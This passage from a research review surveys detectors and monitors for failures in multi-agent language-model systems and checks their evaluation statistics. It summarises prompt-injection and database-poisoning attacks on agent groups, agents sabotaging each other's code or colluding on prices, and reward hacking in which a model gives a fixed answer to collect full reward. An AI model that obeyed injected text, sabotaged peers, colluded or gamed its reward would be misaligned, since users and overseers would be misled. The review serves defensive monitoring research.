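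LumiMAS uses one autoencoder for features of each agent's work, such as running time and token count, and another for embeddings of the text the agents' models wrote. A third combines the compressed output of the first two. Those two process the run in order, so they can also react to a familiar step that occurs at the wrong point in the run.

Solomon and colleagues collected more than 2,000 normal runs for each of seven applications. They then produced failures either by choosing questions likely to produce made-up or biased answers or by attacking the group. The table compares the combined detector with GPT-4o, which judged the agents' inputs and outputs directly. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini.

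| Failure | LumiMAS recall | LumiMAS false-alarm rate | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up answers | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Malicious text in the user's request | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Malicious text on a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| False information in the group's database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

LumiMAS did best on the web-page attack, which lured agents into following one deceptive link after another. It did worst when the attacker planted false information in a database, raising alarms slightly more often on normal runs than on failed ones. On that attack, the text autoencoder alone had a recall of 71% and a false-alarm rate of 28%, so adding the event features made the result worse.

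Half of the test runs contained a failure, which makes the precision higher than it would be if failures were rarer. Across all the attacks and applications, LumiMAS had an average recall of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 27%. If only one run in 20 failed, about 13% of its alarms would be correct. Solomon and colleagues also had a language model review each alarm, which cut false alarms by about 60%. That would raise the precision to about 27% if the model never dismissed a correct alarm.

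The LumiMAS detector takes 0.057 seconds to reach a verdict, compared with more than eight seconds for the quickest language-model judges. However, the researchers tested it on whole logs and did not measure how long before a failure it could have raised the alarm. It also needs retraining when the application changes substantially, for instance when the agents get a different tool. Its autoencoders learn only from normal runs, but the researchers used labelled failures to choose the alarm threshold, so an operator would also need some labelled failures.

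### SentinelAgent: checking the interaction graph

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has one agent oversee the interaction graph. Before a run, this overseer reads the agents' roles and tool permissions and maps every interaction the design allows. A language model then drafts a list of normal behaviours and likely attack paths, and human experts correct it. He and colleagues expect that treating every unlisted path as an attack, though simpler, would cause too many false alarms.

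During the run, the overseer builds a graph of what happens. It checks whether each node is acting within its role and whether each edge carries suspicious content, such as hidden instructions. It also compares the sequence of edges with known attack paths. If a path matches, the overseer rechecks the nodes and edges along it at a more sensitive setting. If it still finds nothing wrong, it passes the case to a person. The output is an alert that names the suspicious agent, message or path.

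One of the two case studies shows why the graph needs these content checks. In an email assistant, a classifier agent sends suitable emails to a responder agent, which can reply on its own. An attacker's email can follow the same path and cause the responder to send false information in the user's name. The shape of the graph is normal, so the overseer has to detect the instructions in the email or the unauthorised recipient.

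The overseer caught the attacks in both case studies, but two case studies are too few to estimate recall or a false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is especially important because the content checks rely on language models, and GPT-4o flagged up to 87% of normal runs in Solomon and colleagues' tests. The design also assumes that nobody can compromise the overseer. Both case studies involve outside attackers, so they don't show whether the graph would reveal agents that turn on each other without outside prompting. SentinelAgent can intervene as well as raise alerts, but whether intervening helps is a separate question.

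### AgentForesight: judging an unfinished run

The auditor in *AgentForesight* gives a verdict after every turn, while the run can still be corrected. It receives the task, a description of the available tools, and every turn so far, including which agent acted, what it wrote and what its tools returned, but not later turns or the outcome. It is instructed to look for the earliest decisive error that the visible evidence supports, and to ignore small slips that an agent corrects within the same turn. It writes out its reasoning, then answers with either "SAFE" or a step number, an agent and a short explanation.

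To train it, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,158 sound runs and 1,114 failed ones in mathematics, coding, and research tasks that require tools such as web search. The sound runs all reached the right answer, and the researchers excluded any that had tool errors or in which a language model judged that an agent had strayed from its goal.

The failed runs came from two sources. For at least 580 of them, the researchers planted an error in a sound run and kept the result if the group then failed, so they knew exactly where the decisive error was. In runs that had failed naturally, GPT-5.4 proposed candidate errors in five separate attempts. Three further checks then tested whether each candidate was real, decisive and the earliest of its kind, and the researchers kept those that passed at least two checks.

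The auditor is a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues tried to train it in a single stage, it learned to answer "SAFE" every time, so they split the training into two stages.

The first stage uses pairs of partial runs that differ by one turn. One stops just before the decisive error, and the right verdict is to continue. The other includes the error, and the right verdict is an alarm. For each partial run x, the model learns to prefer the right verdict v* to a wrong verdict v by minimising

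−log S(β · [log(p(v*|x)/p₀(v*|x)) − log(p(v|x)/p₀(v|x))]),

where p is the probability that the model gives a verdict, p₀ is the same probability before training, S is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the wrong verdict to the right one. Since the two partial runs are otherwise identical, the model can't succeed by reacting to the topic or the length of the conversation.

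The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many verdicts and receives a reward for each. It earns 1 for correctly answering "SAFE" and −1 for a false alarm or a missed error. When it rightly raises an alarm, the reward depends on the details:

reward = w₁ · exp(−(k − k*)²/(2s²)) + w₂ · r,

where k is the step it names, k* is the true step, r is a score for naming the right agent, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The width s sets how quickly the credit shrinks with distance. If s were 1, the first term would earn full credit for the exact step, 61% for a miss by one step and 14% for a miss by two.

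The table shows results on 332 held-out runs. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the model identified the exact decisive step.

| Auditor | Step accuracy | False-alarm rate | Average distance from the true step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 59.5% | 2.4% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 43.2% | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0% | 85.8% | 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained for the task | 36.2% | 46.2% | 2.75 |

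The biggest improvement is the reduction in false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the right step nearly as often but interrupted 43% of the successful runs. Zhang and colleagues' main score, the F1 for identifying the exact step, doesn't reflect this difference because it covers only failed runs.

An operator may care less about the exact step than about whether the auditor raises an alarm at all. The published scores imply that it raised one in 129 of the 163 failed runs (79%) and in only four of the 169 sound ones. If one run in 20 failed, about 64% of its alarms would be correct, a far higher share than for LumiMAS, although the two systems were tested differently.

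Real runs would probably trigger more false alarms, because the filters had removed many successful runs that contained errors, such as runs that recovered from a tool error. Three of the four false alarms in the test also came from runs that recovered from an error. In these maths runs, a verifying agent briefly reported a wrong result and then corrected itself.

The failures may also have been unusually easy to spot because many were planted. AgentForesight's F1 for exact steps was 77 in maths and 79 in coding, where most or all of the failed runs contained planted errors, but only 49 in the research tasks, where most failures were natural. However, the research tasks may simply be harder to judge.

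Zhang and colleagues also tested the auditor on Who&When, the collection of expert-labelled failure logs from 127 systems. AgentForesight identified the right step in 57.7% of cases, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. However, these percentages correspond to 15 of 26 logs for AgentForesight and 16 of 42 for GPT-4.1, which suggests that each score covers only the logs in which that model raised an alarm. If so, AgentForesight found about as many errors as GPT-4.1 but raised fewer alarms.

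None of these figures measures lead time. The average distance of 0.59 is the gap between the step the auditor blames and the step where the error actually occurred, and the blamed step can be earlier than the current one. If the auditor waited until step 10 and then correctly blamed step 3, the distance would be zero even though seven steps had passed. Lead time also depends on where errors occur. Decisive errors tended to come early in the research tasks, but in coding they were concentrated in the second half of the run, which leaves less time to act. Checking is quick, at about one second per turn on a data-centre chip, or about 12 seconds for an average run.

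### ProMAS: forecasting the next move

AgentForesight can flag a mistake only after reading it. *ProMAS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to give a warning before the agent makes its next move, much as the random forest described earlier was meant to forecast premature consensus one round ahead.

ProMAS uses a language model to turn the conversation after each turn into a vector, s(t). The difference between successive vectors, s(t) − s(t − 1), represents what the latest turn changed. Software sorts these changes into a fixed number of types. From past runs, ProMAS then estimates how often a change of type j followed by one of type k belonged to a failed run. Call this share λ(j, k). A small neural network predicts the probability π(k) that the next change will be of type k, and the risk is

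R(t) = Σ π(k) · λ(j, k), over the most probable types k,

with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose an agent has just done a calculation. In the past, the run failed in 75% of cases where a final answer came next and 10% of cases where another search came next. If ProMAS assigns a probability of 0.7 to a final answer and 0.3 to another search, the risk of failure is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.56.

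Zhao and colleagues found that risk tends to rise as conversations grow longer, even when nothing is wrong. ProMAS therefore raises an alarm only if the risk is above a moderate threshold and has just jumped, or if it exceeds a much higher threshold. With a moderate threshold of 0.5 and a minimum jump of 0.1, a rise from 0.40 to 0.56 in one turn would trigger an alarm, but a rise from 0.40 to 0.55 in three equal steps would not, so ProMAS is poorly suited to detecting gradual drift.

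On Who&When, ProMAS identified the exact step of the decisive error in 23.0% of logs. Random guessing scored 14.4%, and the older online monitor MASC scored 21.6%. ProMAS's lead over MASC is about two logs out of 148. Zhao and colleagues give two different scores for the logs from hand-built systems, 19.1% and 14.9%, and ProMAS would have no lead if the lower one were correct. AgenTracer, which reads the complete log after the run, scored 31.9%.

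Zhao and colleagues emphasise that ProMAS had read only 26.8% of the log on average when it raised its alarm, compared with 42.2% for MASC. This measure is closer to a lead time than anything reported for AgentForesight, but an alarm raised at a random early point in every log would score just as well. ProMAS did not identify the right step more than three quarters of the time. Its false-alarm rate is unknown because Who&When has no healthy runs.

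### Simple rules and longer forecasts

A monitor can also work without a trained model. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* studied a group with an orchestrator, a search agent and an execution agent. Its online warning signals cover loops, budget pressure, steps that yield little new information, and unstable tools. An operator can understand these warnings immediately, which is harder with a reconstruction error or a jump in estimated risk.

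The group attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. It produced a usable final answer in 98 runs and failed or stopped without one in the other 67. In the failed runs that triggered a warning, the agents used 58.1% of their tokens after the first warning. This measures lead time and suggests that simple rules can detect some failures before half the tokens are used. But the figure excludes failed runs without a warning and successful runs with one. If many successful runs also loop before recovering, stopping at the first warning would end runs that would have succeeded. Such rules would also miss the misread ferry timetable, which involves no loop, broken tool or unusually high token use.

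Huang and colleagues instead train a monitor on past traces to give warnings. It reached an AUPRC of 0.900 on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, and 0.710 on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, so random guessing scores about the failure rate rather than 0.5. Readers therefore cannot compare the two scores without knowing how often runs fail on each benchmark.

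*Goal-Drift Probes* reports the most impressive forecast, though only for a single agent. It used the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B to predict failures in simulated household tasks three steps ahead, with an AUROC of 0.989. A model's activations may therefore contain warning signs before its behaviour does. But many operators use models hosted by another company and can't see the activations. The experiment also doesn't cover failures that arise between agents, such as two agents undoing each other's work while each still pursues its own goal.

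### MAADBench: a test with known errors

The studies so far tested detectors on different failures, so their scores are little help in judging which kind of detector works best. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detection methods on the same data, which came from groups of agents solving virtual escape rooms where software could check every action.

In one room, the agents find two notes with computer programs. One program contains a syntax error, which marks its note as a decoy. The other note's programs produce the number 16, and the rules add one million to it. The agents must then tell a real thermometer from a fake and raise the real one's 88°C reading by the total. An observer agent finds the clue and the thermometer, a solver works out the number, and an item manager calculates the new reading. Harder rooms have several puzzles, and a planner chooses their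 order.

The software that generates each room also generates its solution, so it can label each action as right or wrong without human help. Ma and colleagues ran 200 rooms with five models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. They varied the models' randomness settings where possible and ran each room with and without a tool for converting units, which produced 5,200 traces for less than $400. Researchers can add new rooms and models at any time, so the benchmark need not go out of date as quickly as a fixed set of logs.

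The comparison of detectors used 17,180 actions, about 20% of which were wrong. Four fifths of the actions were used for training and the rest for testing. The table shows the best AUROC for each kind of training.

| Training | Best method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Gemma 4, a language model, without examples | 0.60 |
| Correct actions only | DOMINANT, which uses a graph | 0.70 |
| A small share of labelled errors | DeepSAD and G-Safeguard | 0.80 |
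| Full labels | XGBoost, which combines decision trees | 0.88 |

Labels made a large difference. The gap between the first and last rows is 0.28, compared with about 0.20 on an established benchmark of ordinary tabular data. This is discouraging for operators, who rarely have thousands of actions labeled as right or wrong.

One reason for the gap may be that the benchmark treats wrong actions as anomalies even when they are common. With GPT-4.1, the item manager calculated the right final reading only 41.5% of the time, so a detector that looks for rare behaviour could flag the correct answers.

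#### Subtle errors

Planning errors were the hardest to detect. Their average AUROC across all the methods was 0.51, almost the same as guessing, compared with 0.64 for errors in solving clues. In the most difficult rooms, solving one puzzle can lock or unlock others. In one example, starting with the scale looks harmless because it unlocks the thermometer and locks nothing, but it eventually makes the room impossible to finish. A warning would be most useful for these errors, since the group may work through several puzzles before it gets stuck.

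Detectors were also slightly worse at catching errors that set off other errors, and they tended to detect problems after they had begun to spread. For puzzles with several wrong actions, Ma and colleagues compared recall for each action with its overall recall. Recall was up to four percentage points lower for the first error in a chain but, among methods with full labels, up to 12 points higher for errors in the middle.

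They also distinguished wrong actions in puzzles the group failed from those in puzzles it solved anyway. Without labelled errors, many detectors were worse at detecting the harmful errors than the harmless ones. An incorrect calculation can look normal and still ruin the result. With full labels, detectors were better at detecting the harmful errors, scoring 0.80 to 0.88 on those in failed puzzles.

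#### Different models

A detector's accuracy also depended on which model the agents used. Errors by DeepSeek-R1 were generally easier to detect than those by the GPT models. The AUROC of the largest Gemma detector, which had seen a few examples, varied by almost 0.38 from one model to another. It varied much less for detectors with more training on labelled errors.

This per-model comparison does not show how a detector would perform on an unfamiliar model, because Ma and colleagues trained and tested on data from the same models. There is good reason to expect a drop in performance, because the models failed in different ways. DeepSeek-R1 picked the right clue only 46% of the time, while the other four did so at least 97% of the time. In planning, DeepSeek-R1 never made a mistake, but GPT-5.4 chose wrongly in about a third of cases. A detector trained only on the other four models would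 have seen few examples of DeepSeek-R1's most common error. Testing this would require leaving one model out of the training data, and an operator should run the same test before relying on an old detector after a model upgrade.

### Why an anomaly is not a conflict

The escape-room agents share a goal and act in a set order. They make mistakes and pass them on, but they have no reason to block or exploit one another. MAADBench can therefore measure how well a detector finds errors, but not conflict. The other tests in this section have much the same limitation, since they cover attacks, planted mistakes and failed tasks.

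Unusual behaviour is often harmless. AgentForesight flagged the verifier that corrected its own sum, although the verifier was doing its job. A group that receives a new tool or finds a shorter way to finish a task will also depart from its old pattern.

Failures can also look ordinary. In one of AgentForesight's test runs, the question was whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera of plants. The manager agent answered "yes" without looking anything up, repeated the answer and submitted it. The run was short and orderly, but the answer was wrong. Agents that collude by matching prices on a public board might also produce an orderly log.

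An anomaly detector can miss even open conflict if the runs used to train it contained similar conflict. Anthropic's agents with incompatible instructions consistently fought over the codebase. An autoencoder trained on those episodes would give sabotage a low anomaly score, and might give its highest score to a group that stopped to negotiate. An operator would first have to check that the "normal" training runs were free of conflict, which already requires some way to recognise it.

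A conflict detector therefore needs data about what agents do to each other's work. If the log recorded more than messages and tool calls, edges in the interaction graph could show, for example, that one agent overwrote another's file, revoked its access or stopped its program. Repeated edges like these in both directions between two agents would suggest a fight, even if every group in the training data behaved the same way. Most of the logs described here lack the detail for this check, because an event such as "agent A used the file editor" does not show whose file the agent changed.

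## How predictors are tested, and whether acting on them helps

An indicator's score depends partly on the test. Researchers can make a weak indicator look strong by defining failure loosely or by choosing the alarm threshold after seeing the results. Even a good score doesn't show that acting on the alarms will reduce failures, because an intervention can also ruin a run that was going well.

### Designing a fair test

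The first step is to define failure independently of the indicator. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, repeated actions triggered a loop warning and could also end the run, which then counted as a failure. Loop warnings and failure were therefore partly linked by definition. The definition should also match what the operator cares about. The same study counted any usable final answer as a success, but a language model graded 30 of these answers and marked only 12 correct.

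Next, someone has to label the failures without seeing the indicator's scores. For early warning, the labels should include when each failure began. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied single models that sometimes start repeating themselves and continue until they reach the length limit. Human reviewers confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops that Claude Sonnet 5 had identified, but accepted the starting point it gave for only 74% to 92% of those. The start of a conflict between agents would probably be even harder to identify.

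The alarm threshold should be fixed before the test. De Negri and colleagues set theirs on separate validation data, using a limit on false alarms. For example, with 200 healthy validation runs and a 5% limit, at most ten runs may trigger an alarm, so the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest peak score.

The test should then credit only alarms that use data from before the onset. De Negri and colleagues show why with a rule that sounds an alarm at the last permitted token. Every looping response reached the length limit, so the rule had an almost perfect AUROC, but it could never give advance warning. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activations. One type of probe had an AUROC above 0.96 at every layer of the model, yet it flagged seven times as much of the text just before the onset at the best layer as at the worst. On two of the three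 models tested, the selected probes' first alarm typically came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop, but on the third it came after the loop had begun.

A less obvious leak of future information also occurs when researchers evaluate a monitor a quarter of the way through each run, as they sometimes do, because nobody can locate that point until the run is over. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, rebuilt a published failure predictor and found an AUROC of 0.63 at the quarter mark, compared with 0.57 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of the run visible. The run's final length alone scored 0.61.

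The fifth step is to compare the indicator with trivial rules, such as sounding alarms at random, flagging long runs or flagging hard tasks. The last is to test it on tasks and models that played no part in its design. Even MAADBench did not test its detectors on an unfamiliar model, but *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that transfer is possible. Its monitor was trained on one model's coding runs and also saved tokens on three other models, once its threshold had been adjusted for each. The test set should include healthy runs as well as failures, to avoid the selection error described earlier for tipping points.

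### Hard tasks and bad runs

Among the trivial rules, predicting failure from task difficulty alone is the most likely to match or beat a failure predictor. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of an agent that attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor could ignore what happens in each run and give every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second.

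Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones gives 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.90. But every pair from the same task is a tie, so the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful runs of the same task is 0.50, which is chance level. An operator could use this predictor to decide which task to attempt, but not which run to stop.

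AUROC measures how often a predictor ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one. In benchmarks with hundreds of tasks, more than 99.9% of these pairs compare different tasks or models. On one collection of 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that used only how often each model failed each task reached an AUROC of 0.945. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, early monitors mostly scored between 0.50, which is chance, and 0.55. Scores tended to improve later in a run, when intervening could save less.

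Failures were also harder to predict in stronger models. Across 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. This is a correlation, but it suggests that monitors developed on older models may do worse on the leading models of late 2026.

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found much the same with seven more recent models. A score based only on how many other models failed a task had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.62 to 0.63 for monitors that read the first 20 steps of the run. The monitors added nothing measurable to predictions based on the task's difficulty and which model was running. These monitors were fairly simple, so a better one might still improve the predictions.

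Both studies cover single agents, mostly on coding tasks. The equivalent test for a group would run the same agents on the same task many times and compare the failed runs with the successful ones. The 304 paired debates described earlier come close to this test because each pair shares a question.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Those debates were half right and half wrong by design, which creates another problem. Precision depends on how often failures occur, so a result from a balanced sample can't be carried over to ordinary use. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate,

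precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Take an indicator with a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 runs.

| Runs that fail | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 150 | 70% |
| 20% | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| 5% | 35 | 285 | 11% |
| 1% | 7 | 297 | 2% |

Only the share of runs that fail changes between rows. The indicator is equally good in each row, and its AUROC would be the same. For precision to stay at 70% when 5% of runs fail, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 30% to about 1.6%.

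An alarm with 11% precision can still be useful. A flagged run is about twice as likely to fail as an average one, which could justify a quick check, such as having a second model read the log, but would rarely justify stopping the run.

### How run length misleads

Longer runs have more chances to trigger an alarm. Suppose an indicator has a 2% chance of crossing its threshold at each step by luck. It will cross at least once in 18% of ten-step runs and 87% of 100-step runs. If failed runs also tend to be longer, the indicator will seem to predict failure even though its alarms are random.

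A developer who writes as JEONSEWON ran into this problem in *I spent a month trying to predict multi-agent AI failures. It failed*, which tested whether groups of agents go in circles or stop producing new information before they fail. To guard against wishful thinking, the developer fixed the signals, the data split and a target AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.80 in advance. A software check also stopped the signal-computing code from reading the labels.

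The signal had an AUC of 0.46. Each run was scored by the signal's highest value, which had a correlation of 0.86 with the run's length, so the score mostly measured run length. Using the average value instead changed that correlation to −0.27, but the AUC fell to 0.42. New information declined slightly more in successful runs than in failed ones. Groups stop producing new information when they are finishing their work as well as when they are stuck, so healthy convergence looked like stalling.

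Reversing the score would turn 0.42 into 0.58, but that would mean choosing the direction after seeing the result, so the reversed score would need testing on fresh data.

This is one informal report, and its labels were unreliable. A language model produced them, and they disagreed with human labels in about a third of the cases that people also labelled. They also described tasks rather than individual runs. Only one of the seven toolkits in the data logged messages between agents, so JEONSEWON could barely test the signal for agents going in circles. The experiment is weak evidence about whether anyone can predict group failures, but it clearly shows how a plausible signal can measure something else.

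Run length can be misleading even when it predicts failure. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that each coding agent's failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than its successful ones. But when different agents attempted the same task, the successful ones took more steps on average (44.0 compared with 39.6). Hard tasks produce both long runs and failures, so a rule that stops long runs would partly be stopping work on hard tasks. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues held both the task and the model fixed, a run's current length predicted failure no better than guessing.

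### When intervening pays

Even if an indicator passes all these tests, whether to act on it is still an open question, as Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) show in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small language model as a critic to predict failure while single agents worked. If the critic's estimated chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's latest action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task.

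The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. But on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38% and Qwen-3-8B's from 57% to 53%, while GLM-4.7's stayed at about 70%. The AUROC was calculated from steps pooled across only 21 test tasks, so it may partly reflect an ability to recognise hard tasks, but the critic's accuracy was not the main problem.

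An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or disrupt one that would have succeeded. Let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it disrupts. The success rate then changes by

p · r − (1 − p) · d.

This is positive when p · r is greater than (1 − p) · d. Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p(r + d) > d, so intervening pays when

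p > d / (r + d).

If an intervention rescues the same share of runs that would have failed as it disrupts of runs that would have succeeded, it helps only when more than half of runs would fail without it. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the failure rate and these two shares in a pilot, by running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention.

One experiment tested intervention on Qwen-3-8B in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. About 89% of runs failed without intervention. Intervening rescued about 12% of failing runs and disrupted about 56% of successful ones, so it would help only if the failure rate exceeded 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. At the 89% failure rate, the predicted gain was about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. At the same rescue and disruption rates, intervening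 would have lowered the success rate of an agent that failed only 40% of the time by about 29 points.

The pilot's estimate of d is uncertain because only about one run in nine succeeded without intervention, and only those runs could have been disrupted. Agents also vary from one attempt to the next, so some of the apparent rescues and disruptions would have happened anyway. These chance changes should roughly cancel in the overall gain or loss, but a small pilot could still show a gain when the true effect is a loss, or the reverse.

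Most of the harm seems to have come from interrupting the agent at all. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B had a success rate of 57% without interventions, 51% when the critic chose when to intervene, and 49% when interventions were equally frequent but randomly timed. In matched comparisons, nearly all the disrupted runs had an intervention in the first two steps, when the agent was often already on the way to a correct answer.

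Better prediction would have helped only a little. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success rates by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added about 7 to 11 points without interrupting any runs, but this requires a perfect judge and doesn't work for actions that an agent can't undo.

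### Resetting a group's conversation

Intervening worked better in the closest test with groups of agents. For *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), Barbi, Yoran and Geva built a detective game in which agents hold different facts and must identify a culprit. In one version, the first agent knows what the culprit looks like and the second knows what each of ten suspects looks like. The first agent asks questions and ends the game by accusing a suspect. In another version, all the agents see the suspects, but each holds different clues about the culprit.

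Barbi and colleagues' monitor estimated the chance of success from how uncertain the model was when it named a suspect. Its inputs were the entropy of the model's output probabilities, two related statistics and the number of turns so far. They trained it on 210 games, chose its settings on 90 others and tested it on 180 more. When the estimate fell below a threshold, the system restarted the game.

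The table shows the gain in the share of games that found the culprit, in percentage points, with one reset allowed.

| Model | Different roles | Same role, different clues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 10.3 | 4.5 |

The largest gain, 17.4 points, came when Llama played with 14 suspects and could reset twice. In GovSim's fishing task, where agents share a lake, the system could not return fish already caught, so it reset only the agents' latest discussion. Qwen-1.5-110B kept the lake from running out of fish in 11 of 20 games (55%), up from seven (35%), though the error margins are wide. GPT-4o already did so in every game, but with resets it used the fish more efficiently.

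The timing of resets mattered, although a second chance might be expected to help somewhat at any time. With Qwen-2.5-72B and different roles, the best monitor raised the success rate from 59.8% to 70.1%, while the worst reached only 62.0%, even though the games were about equally long. The choice of what to reset also mattered. Resetting only the agent that triggered the alarm gave a success rate of 56.6%, which is worse than doing nothing, possibly because the false information remained in the shared conversation.

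Barbi and colleagues read 50 cases in which the monitor had triggered a reset and found a real problem in 76% of them, most often false information from an agent. They did not report how often such problems occurred when the monitor did not trigger a reset, so this figure doesn't show how much better than chance the monitor was. Games also took 1.4 to 1.6 times as many turns on average when one reset was allowed.

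Restarting can help with less reliable alarms than the interventions that Vasudev and colleagues tested require. It improves accuracy whenever a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed than the flagged run. If a fresh game succeeds about 60% of the time, as Qwen's did, restarting helps as long as at least a little over 40% of flagged games would otherwise have failed. The games came from the same generator and had the same number of suspects, so they probably varied less in difficulty than coding tasks do, and low confidence was more likely to mean that a particular game had gone wrong.

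### When a fresh start isn't enough

Restarting flagged runs achieves little if the alarm mainly flags hard tasks. Shi and Assunção illustrate this with an agent that succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. An alarm that flags every hard task and no easy ones has an AUROC of 0.90. But a restarted run on a hard task still has a 10% chance of success, the same as the original, so restarting every flagged run gains nothing. A restart would usually fix the occasional failures on easy tasks, but this alarm misses them.

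*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* reports a similar pattern in coding tasks. Wang and colleagues set their monitor to allow false alarms on about 25% of successful runs. Restarting the flagged runs from scratch raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new attempt could also inspect and reuse code changes from the abandoned one, the rate rose to 71.8%. The new attempt did not see the old conversation, and seeing it might have led the model to repeat its mistakes. Groups of agents might also benefit from restarting with their files but without their earlier discussion, though the experiment tested only single agents.

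A gentler response is to redirect the agents without undoing anything. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation* piloted this on ten tasks, telling a three-agent group to vary its searches after a loop warning and to open its sources after a missing-evidence warning. Eight of the ten runs produced a usable answer, compared with 53 of 86 in the original experiment at the same level. At the original success rate, ten runs would do at least this well about one time in five, so the improvement could easily be luck. The pilot's reported token saving after a warning is based on a single failed run.

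If the aim is to save money, stopping runs early also has to be compared with other ways of spending the budget. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded coding runs under fixed token budgets. On their main collection, adding a monitor that stopped runs early increased the number of tasks solved only when its AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93, far above what early monitors achieved. Using another model's success rates to choose which tasks to attempt worked much better. Zhang and colleagues advise operators not to use AgentForesight's verdicts as an automatic kill switch, despite its low false-alarm rate.

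### Training agents to lower an indicator

Instead of waiting for an alarm, developers can train agents to avoid the behaviour that triggers it. Tang and colleagues did this with the disagreement scores from *The Value of Variance*. After each debate, agent i received the reward

αᵢ · r_intra + βᵢ · r_inter + γᵢ · r_sys + λᵢ · r_task.

The first three terms reward agents for keeping the same answer, agreeing with one another throughout the debate, and ending with a clear and stable majority. The last term is 1 if the majority's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The weights differ between agents, and those that had been more erratic receive stronger rewards for stability.

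The table shows results for groups of five agents.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | System-level uncertainty before | System-level uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 92.3% | 0.285 | 0.058 |
| TruthfulQA | 71.8% | 88.7% | 0.235 | 0.068 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.4% | 91.5% | 0.225 | 0.052 |

These gains are large, but it's unclear how much rewarding agreement contributed to them. Removing any one of the three agreement terms lowered accuracy on GSM8K to between 84.8% and 88.2%, so each term seems to help. But all of these comparisons kept the reward for correct answers, and none used that reward alone, so it could account for much of the improvement.

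The bridge example from earlier shows why the correctness reward matters. Suppose the right answer is 1932. Three agents start with it, and the other two switch to it one at a time. By the paper's formulas, this debate scores 0.6 for stability, 0.67 for agreement between agents and 1 for its unanimous ending, which total 2.27 if each term has a weight of 1. Five agents that all give the wrong answer, 1923, throughout the debate score the maximum of 3. The correctness reward therefore needs a weight above 0.73 for the first debate to score higher.

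In experiments with single models, training without a correctness reward has sometimes raised agreement while accuracy collapsed. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model answer each maths problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the majority. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did in training with known answers. On one dataset, it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while agreement rose sharply because the model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model worked out the correct figure of 68.4 grams, then gave its final answer as 0 and received the full reward.

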